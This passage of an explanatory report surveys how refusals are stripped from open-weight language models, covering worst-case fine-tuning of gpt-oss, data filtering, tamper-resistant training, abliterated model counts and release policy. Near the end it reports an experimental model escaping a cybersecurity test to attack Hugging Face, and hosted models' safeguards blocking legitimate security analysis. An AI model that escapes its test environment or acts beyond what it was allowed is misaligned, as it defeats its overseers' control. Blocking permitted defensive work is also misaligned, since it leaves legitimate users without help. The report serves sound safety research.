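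The product also understates the growth, because a model can get a quarter of the WMDP questions right by guessing. A model that knew nothing and complied with everything would have an E of 0.25. If models guess at random whenever they don't know the answer, a model with 55% accuracy knows about 40% of the answers, and one with 85% accuracy knows about 80%. Knowledge would then double between the smallest and largest Llama models, while accuracy rises by only about half.

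The result for the 405B model is less reliable than the others. The model was too large for the toolkit's removal methods, so the team altered a compressed copy separately, using only further training. All ten models come from generations their developers have since replaced, and Dombrowski and colleagues caution that two families are too few to establish a general trend. TamperBench found that refusals are still easy to remove from Qwen3, which supports part of the finding, but it did not test whether the safety gap keeps growing.

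### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Both benchmarks mainly measure what happens when a model stops refusing, but an adversary might also teach it new skills. Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models that OpenAI released in August 2025, for both risks. They assumed an adversary who had technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

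The researchers first trained a version of the model that almost never refused, without lowering its general ability. They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. The biology version practised on specialist questions with access to a web browser. The cybersecurity version practised on "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable system.

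Wallace and colleagues judged the altered gpt-oss against OpenAI's "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. They compared the altered gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3, which the company had already placed below High. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after extra training on that task.

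After cybersecurity training, scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain. The model already complied with these requests, so there were no refusals to remove. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of its failures to general weaknesses such as managing its time badly and giving up too soon. On harder exercises that imitate an attack on a whole network, every model, including o3, scored zero unless it received hints, so these exercises can't show which model was weakest.

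OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that adversarially trained gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either area. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, since existing ones nearly matched the altered gpt-oss on most tests. The researchers had not altered those models or given them the same tools. Doing so would probably make gpt-oss look less exceptional and the other models more dangerous.

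An altered model that stays below o3 is reassuring only if o3 itself was safely below the High threshold. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, noted that o3 had beaten expert baselines on three of four biology evaluations. The exception was the ProtocolQA test, so much of the case for rating o3 below High depended on it. METR reviewed the method before the release and recommended further checks on this test. OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so it fixed the test and reran all the models.

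METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI counts nine as adopted. Six were urgent, and METR considers five of those carried out. The sixth asked for clear criteria for what counts as High. OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process. It later said that it has internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, fixed in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check the altered model's scores but not how close they came to the threshold for High.

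OpenAI also limited the scope of the review by accepting only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days and by not asking METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published review. METR reports that the approval process led to one material edit but did not change its conclusions.

### Does a developer's own test give an upper bound?

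Tse and colleagues argue that ordinary tests can only set a lower bound on a model's worst-case behaviour, while simulated tampering gives a tighter upper bound. Strictly, tampering tests also set a lower bound, because nobody can try every possible change. If a model can do 5% of a set of dangerous tasks in an ordinary test and 62% in a tampering test, its true maximum is at least 62% and could be 80%.

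A tampering test gives an upper bound on what a particular kind of adversary could achieve only if the tester did at least as well as that adversary would. OpenAI has a fairly strong case that its testing meets this condition. Few outsiders have training methods as good as those it uses for its reasoning models, and some of the biology data took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have. The researchers also tried several other ways of improving the cybersecurity version, and none added more than four percentage points.

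But Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have missed the maximum. Their training sets were small and left out important skills. They gave the model only basic tools, although other researchers had obtained better results by dividing work between several agents. They also did not teach the model the biology that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. METR adds that the assumed adversary excludes some plausible cases. For example, a biology company with more resources might retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and publish the result, which others could then misuse.

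Another difficulty is that developers test a model against the methods available at the time, but users can keep the weights for years. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. They think a well-resourced group could feasibly make that many attempts when searching published code for weaknesses, but that the need for so many would deter attacks on live systems, where hundreds of failures would attract attention. Even with the same weights, cheaper computing would make that many attempts more affordable, and better software around the model could reduce the number needed.

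Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retest a model after any material change to its training, tools or method of release. If a closed model does badly, the company could restrict access to it. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this if an upper bound that was sound at release later becomes too low.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, show that inspecting a model instead of attacking it, for instance by confirming that no dangerous information remains, cannot by itself guarantee that the model will be slow to relearn. Two models can behave identically and contain the same amount of information, yet respond very differently to further training.

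Two models that behave identically at release can change at very different speeds under the same further training. In a toy example, two models each multiply their input by a number w, which is 0 at release, so both output zero for every input. In model A, w is the weight itself, while in model B it is ten times the weight. Training pushes w towards 1. The loss is half the squared distance between w and 1, and each step changes the weight by 0.01 times the slope of the loss. In A, the first step moves w to 0.01, and w needs about 230 steps to reach 0.9. In B, the slope is ten times as steep, so the first step moves the weight to 0.1 and w to 1.

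Anyone with a model's weights can rewrite them into a version that gives the same outputs but may relearn faster. A guarantee based only on what the model contains would therefore have to hold for the fastest-learning version someone could produce. Rosati and colleagues construct a case in which two standard measures of remaining information are both zero and the model still recovers in one training step. This means that a developer has to study how a model responds to training, which again requires deciding which attacks to try. The constructed case doesn't show that real models relearn this quickly.

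### From test scores to real-world harm

Even a perfect search for the worst case would find only the highest score on a test, and a high score may not mean the model could help someone do harm. A model answers a WMDP question by picking the correct option out of four, whereas someone carrying out a complicated task needs help choosing a method, ordering the steps and working out what went wrong.

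Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage from tampering. In the safety gap study, removing models' safeguards by further training left WMDP accuracy almost unchanged, but typically lowered the quality of their answers to open-ended trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points. Editing the weights caused no such loss. An auditor who saw only the multiple-choice results would have concluded that both methods preserved the models' abilities equally well.

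Small differences in accuracy can matter more in a long task than on a test. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model gets each one right independently with the same probability. At 85% per step, it completes the whole task about 20% of the time, but at 55% it succeeds only about once in 400 attempts. Real tasks differ because people notice mistakes and try again, and because some steps need equipment or manual skill that a model's answers can't supply. Still, a rise of 30 points on a multiple-choice test could correspond to a small increase in danger or a very large one.

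OpenAI's tests come somewhat closer to practice. For one test, scientists with doctorates wrote out protocols that they had used in the laboratory and that could not be found online, then asked models what had gone wrong when a step failed. Altered gpt-oss did better than the other open models but, like o3, scored below OpenAI's expert baseline. Taken alone, its strong results on written questions about biological threats would have suggested a greater risk. Wallace and colleagues still describe most of their evaluations as harmless proxies for the difficult steps in creating a threat.

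Dombrowski and colleagues explain that a direct measurement would need realistic dangerous requests with correct answers from experts, and that publishing those answers could help someone do harm. They know of no such benchmark. The product they calculate instead could be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones in WMDP. StrongREJECT has a similar weakness, since a reply can be specific and convincing but wrong.

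## Safeguards designed to survive changes to the weights

A model can fail to answer a dangerous question because it declines to use what it knows, or because it never learned the answer. Someone sending prompts may not be able to tell which, but the difference matters once the weights are public. A small amount of training can remove a refusal, whereas adding missing knowledge requires finding suitable text and training the model on it.

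*Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer for policymakers on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls refusal training "behavioral, not epistemic". The safety gap results fit that description, because removing the Llama models' refusals barely changed their accuracy on biology questions.

Developers who want a safeguard to survive tampering can keep harmful knowledge out of the training data or train the model in a way that makes it harder to alter later.

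### Filtering biology out of a corpus

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried the first approach in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models from scratch with and without text related to biological threats, and tested the models' knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP.

The filter had two stages. First, Llama 3.3 70B extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the relevant subjects, and a program searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the pre-training documents contained too few of them to need further review. A small classifier then reviewed the rest and could keep harmless documents, such as an ordinary biology lesson that mentioned pathogens. Because it processed so few documents, the classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

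The team used a strong and a weak version of this filter. The strong version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keyword search flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main part of pre-training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The weak version did the same in the main part but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

All the models had 6.9 billion weights and the same design as Pythia 6.9B. The team trained each one on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of them in the final stage. For the filtered models, it repeated a little text to reach the same total. It didn't tune any of the models to follow instructions.

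Many WMDP questions can be answered without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of them right, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that shows no options and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer. On that version, the filtered models scored at about chance. On multiple choice, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but a post-training defence called circuit breaking lowered scores further.

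The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology on tests of academic knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. However, they had stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP's biology questions, and none of the models could compete with others of their size, so filtering might still reduce a stronger model's general abilities.

### How long the ignorance lasted

To test the safeguard, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on scientific text about the subjects filtered out of their training data, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered one. By comparison, the best post-training defences last only several hundred steps in outside tests.

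In the most informative test, the team trained the models on harmless Wikipedia articles. The models with circuit breaking quickly regained their biology scores, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The models with circuit breaking can't have learned the missing biology from the articles, or the filtered models would have learned it too. They must have kept knowledge that the filtered models mostly lacked.

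The result is less impressive in absolute terms, because Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of these long training runs would cost about $50. They treat this as the cost of restoring the missing knowledge, which is probably too low, since the filtered models had not caught up when the run ended. Their estimate also assumes that the adversary already has the right text. O'Brien and colleagues think getting that text may be the main obstacle, because WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, though they acknowledge that nobody knows how good the text would have to be.

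Some of the publicity overstated the evidence. In a University of Oxford news item, Casper said that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The models did acquire some of the missing knowledge, and the paper warns that its tests give only a lower bound on what an adversary could achieve.

A later experiment supports that warning. Rosati and colleagues made a second version of the study's strongly filtered model, which gave the same outputs but stored its weights differently. After identical training on biology questions, the second version scored 8.7 percentage points higher than the first on 100 questions it had not seen. The small sample makes the size of the difference uncertain, but the result suggests that rewriting the weights can speed up relearning in a real filtered model, not only in a constructed case.

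### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

A model can use a fact it never learned if the user pastes it into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked the models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract.

Circuit breaking often stopped models from using the passage, even when it contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model also made that model more robust to some other attacks. But none of the defences, alone or combined, held up when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the passage.

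In 2025 the team played down this weakness in a footnote, arguing that a person who could find the passage could simply read it. In the forum post *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, the study's lead author, O'Brien (2026), writes that he had been thinking of the chatbots of the time. He knows how to program, yet he still benefits enormously from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. He now considers filtering insufficient on its own for open-weight models and worries that his paper was too optimistic.

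It is still unclear how much a model's lack of knowledge limits it when it can search for information. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their own field, and the same may be true of models. They knew of no direct test of this on large models.

### Newer tests of filtering

In a similar experiment in 2025, Anthropic trained pairs of models, one with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one without it. Several teams have since tested how the effects of filtering change with model size, mostly using harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

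*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared two ways of filtering training data to remove medical knowledge from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights: removing whole documents and removing individual tokens. Removing tokens lets a developer cut one sentence about food poisoning from an article on farming and keep the rest. For the same loss of biology knowledge, token filtering removed more medical knowledge, and it became more effective as models got larger. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

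The 7,000 figure is probably an extrapolation, since the study's models span only about two orders of magnitude in compute. The ranking of the two methods doesn't depend on that figure.

Document filtering looked much weaker in Rathi and Radford's tests than in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained their models further on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. At the largest size, a document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as a model treated with RMU, a method for "unlearning" knowledge after training. A token-filtered model needed 13 times as many as the RMU model. Part of the disagreement may come from the measure, because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, whereas the WMDP questions test particular facts.

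*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered out the most medical fifth of the corpus, then adjusted the weights once every 50 steps of pre-training to make some of the removed text less probable. Casper and colleagues had suggested that such methods might work better during pre-training than afterwards. The table shows results for models with about 1 billion weights. Its first two columns show how much worse each model was than an unfiltered one at predicting correct answers, so an ideal method would have a high number for medicine and a low one for biology.

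| Method | Added loss, medicine | Added loss, biology | Tokens of medical text needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| DETER | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

The DETER model needed 2.09 million tokens of further training to catch up at predicting medical papers, the measure Rathi and Radford also used. That is 20 times as much as the document-filtered model needed, but only about 0.01% of the text these models saw in pre-training. DETER's advantage over document filtering grew with model size, which is encouraging, although Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker setting for the largest model, so results are not strictly comparable across sizes. DETER also harmed performance on biology less than the other two methods did. On medical questions,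 the DETER model was still behind the document-filtered one when the researchers stopped training.

Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins instead of from text. They left viral proteins out of the training data for models with up to 3 billion weights. This reduced performance on viral proteins, especially in larger models, but hardly changed performance on other proteins. Restoring the lost performance also cost more for larger models, but someone who had the removed data could do it for at most about $80 of computing, even with the largest model. Removing data is a much weaker safeguard when the missing sequences are easy to obtain than when experts have to write the missing text.

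The largest reported use of filtering is in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training corpus and the reinforcement learning tasks. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. Nobody has independently verified the figures. Even if they are right, the filtered model kept about nine tenths of the unfiltered version's score and still beat its predecessor, so an adversary would have little lost ability to restore. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November 2026.

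Filtering also seems to have had little effect on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's worst-case tests as an example of ineffective filtering. But developers rarely report how much data they removed or how they chose it, so it is hard to say why one filter works and another doesn't.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Filtering has to happen before pre-training. A developer with a finished model can instead try to make it resist later changes, and the best-known way is to simulate those changes during training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, one of the defences that TamperBench tested. In simplified form, training minimises

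$$\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{safety}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda\, L_{\text{general}}(\theta)$$

where θ stands for the model's weights and a(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack a. The first term is the average safety loss across the simulated attacks, and the second penalises any loss of general ability, with λ setting its importance.

Suppose one version of a model complies with 2% of dangerous requests at release and 80% after a simulated attack, while another complies with 5% and 40%. Ordinary safety training would favour the first version because it optimises only for behaviour at release, while TAR would favour the second because it also optimises for behaviour after an attack.

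TAR's developers reported that it was the first method to withstand their attacks. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because two earlier re-evaluations had found that it resisted further training poorly and made models less fluent and less capable. Hossain and colleagues later found a similar loss of ability. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested TAR and a newer defence, SEAM, against two attacks that involve no further training. The attacks raised the success rate of harmful requests against the defended models from below 10% to between 16% and 97%, so the models still held the knowledge needed to answer them. A defence trained against one kind of tampering may offer little protection against another.

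Other defences are meant to make safe behaviour depend on more of the model's internals, so that no single direction controls it. One of them, circuit breaking, trains the model so that, at several layers, its activations for harmful text become perpendicular to the original ones, while those for harmless text stay the same. If the original activation was (3, 4), training might move it to (4, −3). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding gives 12 − 12 = 0, so a later layer that responds to the original direction receives no signal from the new activation.

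*Deep Ignorance* reports that training on Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking, the most tamper-resistant method available according to an earlier benchmark.

The 2026 study of TAR and SEAM also proposes a defence, ART, that simulates the removal of refusals during training and penalises any harmful answers that result. This should push the model to rely on more than one refusal mechanism. ART reduced the success rate of attacks in every setting its developers tried and could be combined with TAR, but no combination lowered the success rate to its level without an attack. Like TAR, ART is limited because it prepares the model for an attack its developers had in mind.

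Latent adversarial training uses changes to activations instead of changes to weights. At each step, a search looks for a small change δ to the model's activations that makes it misbehave as badly as possible, and training then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well anyway:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; L_{\text{safety}}(\theta, \delta)$$

The limit ε keeps the change small. Latent adversarial training aims to bring out harmful abilities that ordinary prompts would miss, and to train against those too. Its developers claimed only a modest improvement in resistance to tampering. When O'Brien and colleagues added it to circuit breaking, it helped against some adversarial prompts but made little difference overall, and training on Wikipedia articles undid the combination too. Casper had helped to develop latent adversarial training, so this wasn't a fully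 independent test, though he had no obvious reason to understate its benefits.

### Which techniques researchers favour

The UK government's AI Security Institute rates the available techniques for open-weight models in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. It considers training data curation, which reduces the risk, and full-access audits, which measure it, to be among the most important. In a full-access audit, testers get the weights and can examine altered copies, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The institute is much less positive about tamper-resistant fine-tuning, noting that a few dozen training examples can undo current methods within minutes. It sees some value in releasing content filters alongside a model, since these can prevent accidents and stop unsophisticated users.

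The institute describes its ratings as the best guesses of its technical staff. Some of its researchers also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so the high rating for data curation is partly a judgement of their own work. The later experiments, by other teams, support ranking the best forms of filtering above post-training defences, but they also show that neither can withstand much further training.

Casper and colleagues, several of whom also co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, set out 16 open technical problems. Three concern training data, three training methods, and four tampering tests. The rest concern releasing models in stages and tracing copies after release. Some of the open questions are basic, such as whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filtering, and whether a model can pick up a dangerous ability from documents that are harmless one by one. No defence both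 survives tampering and stops a model from using harmful information found with a search tool. Researchers mostly test defences against further training, although compressing a model or merging it with another can also weaken its safeguards.

Developers could also teach a model false information about dangerous procedures. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by adding rewritten biology papers to the final stage of pre-training. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the papers familiarised the models with biological terms, which helped them guess.

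### What filtering costs

Filters remove useful text as well as dangerous text. In *Deep Ignorance*, the keyword search flagged nearly twice as many documents in the final stage as the classifier then removed, so the classifier rated almost half of what the strong filter discarded there as harmless. Filtering does the most damage to knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Every method in Glarou and Jaggi's comparison made the model worse at biology, although the target was medicine. The problem may be harder to avoid in computer security, where attacking and defending a system require much of the same knowledge.

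The losses may also be uneven. Casper and colleagues list the many languages of web text and biases in content moderation among the obstacles to filtering at scale, and audits have found that toxicity filters remove some groups' writing more than others'. An English keyword list could remove a subject from the English part of a corpus and leave it in the rest. A developer may discover such mistakes only at the end of a long training run and have to start again.

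Filtering training data works poorly against harms that require no rare knowledge. A model can write an insult using ordinary words, and it can attempt to comply with a harmful request even if it lacks the knowledge to succeed. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained on data filtered to remove toxic or harmful content were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that a model has to be able to recognise toxic text to avoid producing it, whereas precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents and can be kept out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Casper and colleagues report that filtering can also fail on narrow scientific topics.

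Rathi and Radford's results fit this explanation. They trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary ones. It probably only had to detect unfamiliar material in a question. That wouldn't help with toxic text, which mostly consists of familiar words. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, so filtering whole documents may produce a less useful assistant.

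More capable models may also work out what a filter removed. A commenter on O'Brien's posts argued that a model with a good grasp of physics and chemistry could reconstruct dangerous knowledge from first principles, and that preventing this would require weakening its general abilities. *Deep Ignorance* provides little evidence either way, because its models have only 6.9 billion weights and no instruction tuning, and such models are poor at that kind of reasoning. O'Brien now expects aggressive filtering to work for a while and then fail as models improve.

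## What the audits mean for decisions to release models

Neither filtered training data nor tamper-resistant training has withstood much further training. A developer who publishes a model's weights should therefore assume that some users will get whatever help the model can give. The developer can't withdraw the model if it later proves more dangerous than the tests suggested.

Delaying a release can therefore be worthwhile. Suppose a developer sees a 5% chance that its model would cause 100 units of harm if published, and expects that offering it only through a website for six months would reveal the danger 60% of the time. Waiting then prevents 0.05 × 0.6 × 100, or 3 units of harm on average. If the delay does 2 units of harm to businesses and researchers, the developer should wait. But if similar open models would cause 80 of the 100 units anyway, waiting prevents only 0.6 units, which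 is less than the harm from the delay. People who disagree about open weights mostly disagree about these numbers, which nobody can estimate well.

### Counting modified models

People remove safeguards from published models and share the results. Copies altered so that they no longer refuse are called "abliterated" models. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, says that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 of them, compared with about 600 in 2024. The newsletter Transformer put the number at more than 6,500 in July.

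*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) had already reported more than 11,000 uncensored models in August 2025, using a different method. Its researchers started with a small set of labelled examples and used a classifier based on how models and datasets are related, for instance through fine-tuning, merging or compression. This method can find altered models whose names don't indicate the change, and it covers more kinds of alteration, but the classifier also makes mistakes. Because the methods differ, the 11,000 and the 6,000 shouldn't be treated as points in the same trend.

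None of these figures measures harm. The number of listings doesn't show how many people use the models, and one altered model that a million people download matters more than thousands that nobody runs. The same model can also be listed several times in differently compressed versions, and part of the tenfold rise since 2024 may reflect the growth of Hugging Face. People run these models on their own computers, so neither the developer nor the platform can see what they ask. Some uses are legitimate, such as cybersecurity research or police simulations of possible attacks.

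Removing a model's refusals may also make it less useful. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point, notes that removal may not work on the largest models and can make them perform worse. It also distinguishes compliance from uplift, which is how much the model adds to what a user could do without it. A model that complies may provide no uplift if its answers are wrong or easy to find elsewhere.

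The counts also miss some harm, because a model may have had few safeguards to remove. According to the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), the group AI Forensics found that seven of nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face produced fake nude images even when no one tried to get around their safeguards.

Investigations of actual attacks would provide better evidence. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. That is evidence of misuse, but it doesn't show how much the attacks depended on the model.

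### What hosting platforms can do

ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a summary from a policy-tracking service, lists a ban on all sexual material involving minors. People who upload something that others could use to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terrorist material must first take steps to reduce that risk. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts. The thousands of listings suggest that it doesn't treat removing refusals as a violation in itself.

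Removing a model from one site may only move it to another. In 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. Users then organised to download the models and upload them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A ban can still make a model harder for casual searchers to find, which may be worth something, but it won't stop a group that has already made copies from sharing them.

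Platforms could also control who publishes models. Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source* discusses letting only verified members upload models, or checking developers' profiles before giving them access to certain features. Either measure would make it harder for independent researchers and hobbyists to take part. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of public policy, fears that repeated attacks on open platforms could force them to restrict access.

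### Added risk compared with existing models

A developer deciding whether to publish a model needs to know how much the release would add to what people can already do. Researchers call this the marginal risk:

$$\Delta R = R_{\text{with release}} - R_{\text{without release}}$$

where R is the expected harm over some period. A dangerous model can have a low marginal risk if an equally capable one is already available, while a less dangerous model can have a high one if it is much cheaper to run than anything before it.

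For a fair comparison, testers have to alter and equip the existing models in the same way as the new one. OpenAI did not do this in its tests of gpt-oss. The marginal risk of a release also depends on what would happen without it. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, quotes the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica, who doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious users, because others publish them too. If he is right, the marginal risk of any one American release is small.

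Many small increases in capability can add up to a large one. Suppose the best open model can complete 40% of a set of dangerous tasks, and each new release raises that by three percentage points. If each decision is based only on the latest increase, all ten of the next releases would be approved because each increase looks unimportant, even though together they raise the figure to 70%.

DeepSeek has built marginal risk into its release policy. It published a summary of the policy on 3 December 2026, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. It sets three levels, which Inc. Russia describes as follows:

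| Level | Capability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open models | Standard checks |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open models, below the leading closed ones | Further risk assessment and approval by an ethics committee, possibly a staged release |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

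If an L3 model fails its condition, DeepSeek may delay it, replace it or limit some of its abilities. An L3 rating in one risk area is enough to trigger the strictest rule. Argumenty i Fakty reports that the company will test models without their protective filters. The ratings should therefore depend less on refusals that users can remove.

These levels are relative, so a model's level can change as other developers make progress. A model that reaches L3 today could fall to L2 once the leading closed models improve, and to L1 once a stronger open model appears, even though its own abilities haven't changed. Relative levels make sense if the only concern is marginal risk, but they don't limit how dangerous open models can become.

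### The case for publishing weights

On 24 July 2026, a group of companies published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging the US government to avoid premature restrictions on open models. The original lists 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face. A few days later, PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* reported 77. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend after the letter was published, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy of the letter, reports more than 270 signatories as of 3 August.

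The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models with comparable abilities. They add that outsiders can find faults in open models that might go unnoticed in closed ones, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

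The research on refusals supports the point that open weights help outsiders find faults, because they could not have located refusal directions or compared nine kinds of tampering through a chat interface. These faults are harder to fix than flaws in open-source software, though. Software users protect themselves by installing the corrected version, but a corrected model prevents misuse only if the person misusing the original installs it.

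An attack that month gave the signatories a good example of defensive use. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion by a swarm of AI agents. The company first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events using leading language models through commercial interfaces, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company's systems.

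Hall recounts that investigators later traced the intrusion to an experimental OpenAI model that had escaped from a cybersecurity test. The attacker was a closed model and the defender used an open one, which fits the letter's claim that closed models are not inherently safe, though this is only one incident. The closed models failed because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Providers could partly solve this by giving verified security teams fewer restrictions, but that would not keep the data in-house. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

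### Testing before release

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that it considered those without dangerous capabilities a public good. US officials had reportedly considered stopping American companies from using Chinese open models. Amodei argued that such a restriction would not reduce misuse, because the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

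Anthropic instead wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, is released. This approach is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to decide in advance whether open models are dangerous. Weak models would be exempt, capable models that passed could be released, and decisions would be based on evidence about each model rather than arguments about openness in general.

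Amodei also disputed the claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Defenders may fare better in cybersecurity, since they can use the same model to find and repair a flaw before an attacker exploits it. A single rule for all dangerous capabilities could therefore be too strict in one field and too lax in another.

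Both sides have commercial interests in the outcome. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Google and OpenAI also sell access to closed models, but they signed the letter.

Tests of open-weight models would have to include altered copies, and even then they would set only a lower bound on what a model could do later. Much of the danger may also come from software that others add. Hall cites Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, who points to programs that turn a chatbot into an agent able to run code and open files. Amodei accepts that, to be effective, testing would have to be global, including in China. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* cites an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. The companies may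 have tested others without publishing the results.

The European Union already requires some testing. Article 51 of its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Article 55 requires the developers of such models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and also to reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties still apply if the developer publishes the weights, but Article 55 does not explicitly require testers to try removing the safeguards.

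Training a model takes roughly six operations per weight per token, or about 2.5 × 10²³ operations for Olmo 3 7B and 6.3 × 10²⁴ for Apertus 70B. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold for a general-purpose model at 10²³, as PPC Land notes. Both models exceed that threshold but fall below the one at which systemic risk is presumed. Computation is only a rough guide to danger, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk if it has other evidence.

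The Act does little to regulate people who publish altered copies of models. Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally counts as its new provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training computation, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

### Restricting access or withholding the weights

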